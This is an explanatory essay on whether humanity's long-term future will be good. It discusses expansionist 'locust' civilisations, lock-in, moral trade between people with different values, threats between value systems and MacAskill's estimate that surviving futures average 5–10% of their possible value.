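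Whether locusts could take what others already hold depends on whether defence in space is easier than attack. The same commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that it is, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is wary of anybody's confidence about space warfare, of which there are no examples. Even if defence is easier, it would protect only the galaxies one had already reached, and it might fail against a weapon that destroys everything. The commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that could spread and destroy whatever it met. With such a weapon, a group with few resources could ruin the future for everyone.

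Selection might even favour good values. Wei Dai suggested that a civilisation must do philosophy well, and be moved by the results, to become truly powerful. If that is right and philosophy leads to the moral truth, the most powerful civilisations would have good values, and France would fall behind because it thinks badly. Another commenter on Buhler's post added that a civilisation searching for moral truth has a reason to avoid extinction, if only to continue the search.

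Philosophy that makes a civilisation more powerful may not improve its conduct. Wei Dai's examples were logic, science and some speculative ideas about trade and extortion. A locust civilisation would welcome all of these because they help it expand, but it would have no such reason to accept a proof that it should stop. For Wei Dai to be right, a civilisation would have to be moved both by useful conclusions and by ones that go against its interests, or by neither. Humans do seem able to have one disposition without the other.

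The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman gave a different reason to expect selection for decency. They thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing terrible weapons, leaving the galaxy to those that had learned mutual respect. Hanson quotes this argument as an example of the intuitive theorising he wanted to replace. The argument is plausible for civilisations prone to nuclear war among themselves, but self-destruction wouldn't remove a united and careful civilisation that was peaceful at home and ruthless towards everybody else.

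### Patience and saving

Competition over wealth might favour altruists in another way. Forethought points out that people who care about others impartially have a reason to save, because invested money can help more people later. They may also have more children. They could come to own most of the world without persuading or coercing anyone.

Suppose investments return 5% a year. Patient people reinvest all their returns, while everyone else spends enough that their wealth grows by only 2%. If the patient start with 1% of the world's wealth, they will have half of it after about 160 years. Christiano's optimism about the future relied on this kind of growth.

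Patience doesn't guarantee good aims, however. People can save for centuries to fund missionary work, to extend their own lives or to build themselves larger monuments. The colonists in Hanson's model have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the advancing wave, but their only aim is to keep up with it. Patience may also be a moral mistake. Forethought allows that it could be right to value future goods less than present ones, in which case savers would be making the world worse.

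Saving also favours altruists only until they start giving. Suppose they give away 1% of their wealth each year, so that it grows by 4% instead of 5%, while an equally rich group of misers gives away nothing. After 500 years the altruists have less than 1% of the two groups' combined wealth. They can avoid this by giving nothing until the end, as Shulman's expanders do, but then they have to keep the same aim for centuries without acting on it. People who save for that long may come to value the fortune itself. Carlsmith sees this as a general danger, because wanting power or resources for their own sake may give people a competitive advantage.

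### Lock-in and the cost of control

Selection and saving both take time, and lock-in may happen first. Lock-in is an early decision or event that fixes values or institutions so that later people cannot change them. Forethought lists it among the "blockers" that could prevent a very good future even if everybody came to want one. If a government allocates the galaxies soon after people become able to reach them, patient savers won't have time to buy them. The opposite danger is that nobody decides anything, and evolutionary forces determine the future even though nearly everyone shares the correct moral view. Forethought also mentions false beliefs about facts that spread so well, and discourage doubt so strongly, that people can't get rid of them.

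Lock-in would protect good values as effectively as bad ones. If Denmark and France signed a permanent, enforceable agreement to divide space before the race began, France's faster growth would no longer matter. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that the kind of colonists who end up in space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. People who fear competition therefore have a reason to want early and lasting agreements, but such agreements could also lock in mistakes, which gives people who think humanity is still wrong about a lot a reason to fear them.

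Carlsmith feels both fears. Since no treaty would appeal to locusts, the usual remedy is to stop anyone from creating them, or to keep them too weak to matter. That could mean limits on space colonisation, reproduction, new technology and military power. He compares this approach to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Prevention might not even be possible, because the authorities would have to foresee threats, settle their own internal conflicts, and keep their values from drifting without forbidding anyone to learn. They would also have to deal with partial locusts, such as companies or states that value growth a little too much but aren't monstrous.

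People who call for control usually imagine the version they favour, but they may get a different one. Carlsmith lists totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence and the vices of exclusive guilds as possible results. Restraint could also leave a civilisation too weak to resist aliens who had never restrained themselves, though he guesses that life is too rare for us to meet any.

How much risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on how bad free competition would be. Suppose free competition would achieve a fraction *c* of the future's potential value, successful restraint would achieve all of it, and restraint that turned into tyranny would achieve none. Restraint is then the better choice only if its chance of success is greater than *c*. The commenter estimates that locusts would destroy about 20% of that value, which makes *c* 0.8, so restraint would need more than an 80% chance of success.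 If tyranny would be as bad as success would be good, restraint would need more than a 90% chance. But if locusts would destroy nearly all of that value, *c* is close to zero, and even an unreliable attempt to stop them could be worthwhile, provided that tyranny would be no worse than an empty universe.

A locust world might not be worthless. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether such intelligence comes with consciousness. They might also cooperate with one another, though he notes that those who gain from being nice to their equals are often not nice to the weak. He still finds it plausible that such a world would be really bad, and concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least against locusts. When an audience member said this sounded like what liberal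 democracies already do to capitalism, he more or less agreed.

However, liberal democracies can repeal a regulation that turns out badly, whereas a ban on locusts would have to hold for as long as anyone could build one. It would also have to start before any strong locusts existed, when people knew least about what they were forbidding. Forbidding only agents that value expansion for its own sake would leave most other questions open, so a mistake would do less harm than one in a complete plan for the future. But enforcing even that ban across many galaxies would require an authority that nobody could grow stronger than, and its officials could use the same power to stop anyone from correcting them.

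## If only some people, or none, aim at the good

A good future may not require everyone to agree on what is good. A multimillionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Forethought suggests that people who want to promote the good could make similar trades with people who want other things. The future could then be good even if only a small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, held the correct moral view and acted on it.

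### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

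A moral trade is an exchange that leaves each party judging the world better by its own moral view. Ord defines the term more broadly, as any trade that differences in moral views make possible. For example, Victoria could pay a neighbour to stop eating meat, even if he only wanted the money. Similarly, people who cared about digital minds could pay selfish or indifferent owners to treat those minds well.

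Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers for gun rights and his for gun control. They could both give the money to Oxfam instead. Both can prefer this even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Rebecca then believes that the two political donations together would help her cause as much as a $500 gift to her campaign alone. She should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

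Many people say they would accept such a deal. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked 2,244 Americans to imagine having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposite one. Asked whether they would agree to both give to a charity instead, 86% said yes when the causes concerned party politics and 73% when they concerned abortion. In the last days before the 2024 presidential election, 83% of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans accepted a similar deal in favour of public parks. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% against 88%), and they are presumably more likely to donate in real life. Nobody had to give up any money, so these figures probably overstate how many people would go through with a deal. The website Repledge tried to arrange such trades before the 2012 election but never completed any. Ord suspects that legal problems were the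 reason, while Pelc blames a lack of funds.

The same reasoning applies to struggles over the whole future. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to prevent the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning control, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The two sides could then agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If each side values this deal at 60, both get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

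### Dividing the galaxies

The gains are much larger in Forethought's main example. Most people in it want a common-sense utopia and would be almost fully satisfied with one that filled the Milky Way. A small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want.

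Suppose the utilitarians have 1% of the power and, without trade, would get 1% of every galaxy. They trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of all the others. The majority gains a little more of the only galaxy it cares about. The utilitarians lose their share of one galaxy in 20 billion, but the value they achieve rises almost a hundredfold.

This bargain is so good because the two groups want different places and one group is easily satisfied. Groups could also trade because one is more patient, or more willing to accept a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. But the terms quickly get worse for the other group if the majority has any use for distant galaxies, as it would if some of its members wanted ever more monuments or converts.

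### When bargaining achieves little

The same resources can sometimes serve different aims. Hedonists who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If the two groups are equally powerful and value rises in proportion to resources, each could instead take half the resources and achieve half of what it could with all of them. The shared society is better for both only if each group gets more than that from it.

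Compromise may be difficult for people with very precise aims. Rosa wants huge numbers of small circuits that feel content, and Karim wants large minds that understand difficult things. A large, contented mind would use far more matter than Rosa thinks necessary, and Karim may see contentment as a waste of computing power. Forethought therefore expects little gain from trade between people who think value keeps rising in proportion to resources, unless their aims are compatible.

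If that is right, much depends on how many resources people with the correct moral view control before any bargaining. People who want to do good may be unusually likely to want unlimited resources, so they would make up a large share of the people competing for distant galaxies. Forethought guesses that if 1 person in 100 is altruistic, about 1 in 10 of those who want unlimited resources will be. But altruists disagree with one another, and great wealth may lead many other people to want unlimited resources too.

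Two similar views may gain less from trade than two very different ones. Suppose Annie and Bob both think that worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Their shared priority puts them in competition, because each values only temples devoted solely to their own god, and no temple can satisfy both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so she might let Annie choose the god if Annie builds her temples without cutting down the forest.

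Victoria and Paul could trade because each cared relatively little about the other's main concern. Pelc argues that political polarisation makes such trades harder. If opinions on diet, poverty, religion and guns all line up with party loyalty, people have fewer concessions they can make without giving up something they care about strongly. In theory, a population in which everyone had a different favourite cause and no view on the others could do as well through trade as one that agreed completely.

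A few people may refuse even a fair division. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the value of all of it, so she would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything. He also notes that offering people money can make them less willing to compromise on something they consider sacred, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value in return.

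### Who has power, and who keeps their word

In a bargain, each side can demand roughly what it could expect to get by fighting, so a correct moral view with no powerful supporters has no influence on the outcome. Concentrated power is therefore a serious obstacle. If one person in a million holds the correct view, a random group of 10 million people would almost certainly include someone who does, but a random group of 1,000 rulers would have only about a 0.1% chance. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and people who fight their way to power may be even less likely to hold the correct view.

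Majority rule can also block trade, because a majority may ban something it doesn't care for even if a minority values it enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit although some people value them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society.

The timing of a bargain also matters. People who are not yet rich might give up their claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but once they have that life, they may want the galaxies to satisfy their remaining wants. People today also don't know what they would value after long reflection, so they might agree on a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew how it would turn out for them. These are reasons to bargain early, but an early bargain could lock in terms that people accepted out of ignorance.

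Both sides also have to trust each other. In Pelc's first survey, the specific worry that people chose most often was that the other person would not keep the deal. Paul can ask to see Victoria's donation receipts, and both can deposit money that they will lose if they cheat. Paul will find it harder to know whether Victoria would have given the 1% anyway. If she would have, he has given up meat for nothing. Ord thinks contract law cannot help here, because the doubt is about what would have happened without the deal. He expects such trades to work best over short periods and between people who know each other's character.

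Future technology might solve the problem of cheating. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty and let each other verify this. That would take major advances in reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Distance would also be a problem. Tomasik calculates that sending representatives to the centre of our supercluster of galaxies and their decisions back home could take 110 million years. The inhabitants of a distant galaxy could also destroy any inspectors who arrived. He thinks people would find it easiest to divide the universe before the first ships leave.

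Even a completed trade could make the world worse according to the correct moral view, especially if neither party holds that view. Ord considers this unlikely because he thinks our moral views probably cluster near the truth. His answer is less reassuring if the truth is as strange as Forethought expects, and barely reassuring if acting on a nearly correct view would still lose most of the value.

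### Threats

People can get resources by threatening to do something others hate, instead of offering something others want in trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed.

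Trade can be hard to distinguish from extortion. Ord notes that someone might start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering to pay if their offers backfired. But people can't protect themselves from threats just by not making offers.

People with the correct moral view may be at a disadvantage, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could lose most of their resources even if no one carries out a threat. If people do carry out threats, a small share of resources could do enormous damage. For example, if a unit of resources can do 19 times as much harm as good, spending 5% of all resources on threatened harms would cancel the good done with the other 95%.

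How much threats matter therefore depends on the theory of value. The table gives Forethought's judgements of whether bargaining would lead to a mostly-great future (more than half as good as the best feasible one).

| Theory of value | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, with bads subtracted from goods before scoring, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
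| The same, but bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, with goods and bads scored separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative | Likely |
| Value rises without limit, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | Uncertain, and doubtful unless aims are compatible | Doubtful unless aims are compatible |
| Value rises without limit, and bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely | Doubtful unless aims are compatible |

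Preventing threats would therefore help most on theories where value has an upper limit but bads weigh heavily or count separately, because even nearly all the possible good might not make up for the harm. Forethought thinks preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice. It admits that it has not studied the subject closely, and that researchers publish little because spreading the ideas could make threats more common. It also doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

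### Good outcomes that nobody aims at

Perhaps people can make the future good by pursuing what is best for themselves, even if nobody aims at the good. Humanity has become vastly richer over the past few centuries in much the same way, although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. People get richer by trading and cooperating with others who also want to get richer. Adam Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker rather than to their benevolence.

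If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, people are extremely unlikely to reach one without trying, unless something reliably connects their aims with the good. Adam Smith's baker has a selfish reason to please his customers, because they pay him. People who never come to exist can't pay anybody, so nobody has a selfish reason to create them merely because their lives would be happy. Someone might also profit from creating digital servants whose lives are bad. And if the beauty of nature matters in itself, it may matter even when it benefits no one.

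The connection would be stronger if two philosophical views were both true: that the value of the future is the total welfare of everyone in it, and that having an experience reveals how valuable it is. People seeking the best for themselves would then tend to discover the same wonderful experiences and fill their lives with them. A world of such people might be close to the best possible one.

Forethought sees some merit in both views but thinks nobody should be confident in either. Even if both are true, a selfish person would have no reason to bring about experiences that only a very different mind could have. He might have a reason if he stopped caring about personal identity, but his motives would then look much more impartial than selfish. People also may not want what is best for them. Even if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, many people would refuse to become machines for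 producing it, perhaps reasonably.

Some things might be good in themselves and also useful for almost any purpose. People with very different aims will probably all want to gain knowledge, build complex systems and accomplish feats of engineering. If these are good in themselves, even people who care only about power or monuments will create some value by accident.

People who want something good only as a means to something else will probably create much less of it than people who want it for its own sake. A woman who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than a collector who wants as many as possible. An empire that wants knowledge only to build better weapons has no reason to study a question with no military use. Useful things could also be bad in themselves, and the most valuable things might have no other use. So self-interest and curiosity could make the future far better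 than the present and still leave it far short of the best. That could be enough for a mostly great future if a wide range of futures counts as one.

### An estimate of 5% to 10%

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future will on average have less than 1% of the value it could have. According to Forethought, the arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

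The estimate is an informed guess, not the result of a calculation. It is also an average, so it doesn't mean that the future will probably be 5% to 10% as good as it could be. A 7% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 93% chance of one with almost no value would give about the same figure.

MacAskill uses such numbers to compare avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes with improving the futures in which people avoid them. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72%. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the risk. These figures measure the room for improvement, but nobody knows whether a year of work could achieve more by reducing the risk or by improving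 surviving futures. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his position.

### Acting as if agreement were possible

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should act mainly on the assumption that many different minds would agree about the good under the right conditions. They reject the conclusion that you should seek as much power as you can, which may seem to follow if nobody else will come to share your values and only a future that closely matches them is good.

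Their main reason is that a person can probably achieve more if this assumption is true. Suppose there will be almost no agreement, and you have a billionth of the world's power. Suppose also that trade and luck put the future on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If you spent your life seeking power, you might multiply both figures by a hundred, which would add about a millionth of the possible value.

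Now suppose that broad agreement is possible, the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving future would have 10% of its possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add the same amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devoted her life to the problem could raise it by more than that. This is optimistic, since it implies that 20,000 such people could remove the whole 20% risk if their effects added up. But increasing one's power a hundredfold is also an ambitious goal.

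Their other reason, which they call much more debatable, is that if there is broad agreement, you may care more about what happens. MacAskill expects that he would then, on reflection, care a great deal about how people use distant galaxies. If there is little agreement, he thinks his values on reflection would probably be closer to common sense.

Neither reason is evidence that people will agree. The argument is like advice to a student who doesn't know whether an exam will be easy enough for her to pass. She should study as if it will be, because otherwise studying won't help. The argument stops being useful if broad agreement is so unlikely that the larger effect someone could have in that case doesn't make up for it.

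### Whether to aim for steady improvement

Some readers doubt that people should aim at a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching one to sailing to a small, distant island. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on their essays instead compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. Since the essays suggest that the ship will probably miss the island, he thought people should improve the ship so that it reliably moves to better waters. They would then gain something along the way even if they never reached the island.

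Moorhouse agreed that the island comparison could mislead, because people can ask how well life is going on board, and the value of the voyage may depend on the route. He also found it plausible that the plan most likely to produce a great future could be a bad one, for example if it meant giving somebody enormous power and hoping for the best. He argued that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is a useful rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value. He was open to the view that it would be wrong to take the action with the highest expected value if it were a desperate long shot.

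Neither aim is better in general. If most futures have 5% of the possible value, raising them all to 6% is worth slightly more than adding one percentage point to the chance of a perfect future, so the choice depends on which change is easier to make. A future with a small fraction of the best possible value could still be wonderful. Elsewhere in the thread, Moorhouse warned against treating a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as empty, since all the joy and freedom in it would be real.

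In practice, both aims may require much the same actions. Moorhouse hoped so, and pointed out that concentrated power looks bad for both. MacAskill also rejects steering towards any fixed picture of the ideal future, because he thinks people today have almost no idea what it would look like. He would rather reach "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they are. He thinks viatopia would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral views and careful decision-making, so aiming for it seems a lot like improving the ship.

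Improving society soon can still conflict with reaching the best society. Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* discusses cases where the nearest improvement would move a society away from the best one. For instance, dividing the galaxies soon might please nearly everyone alive and prevent a war over them, but it might also give away resources that people would need for something much better that nobody has thought of yet.
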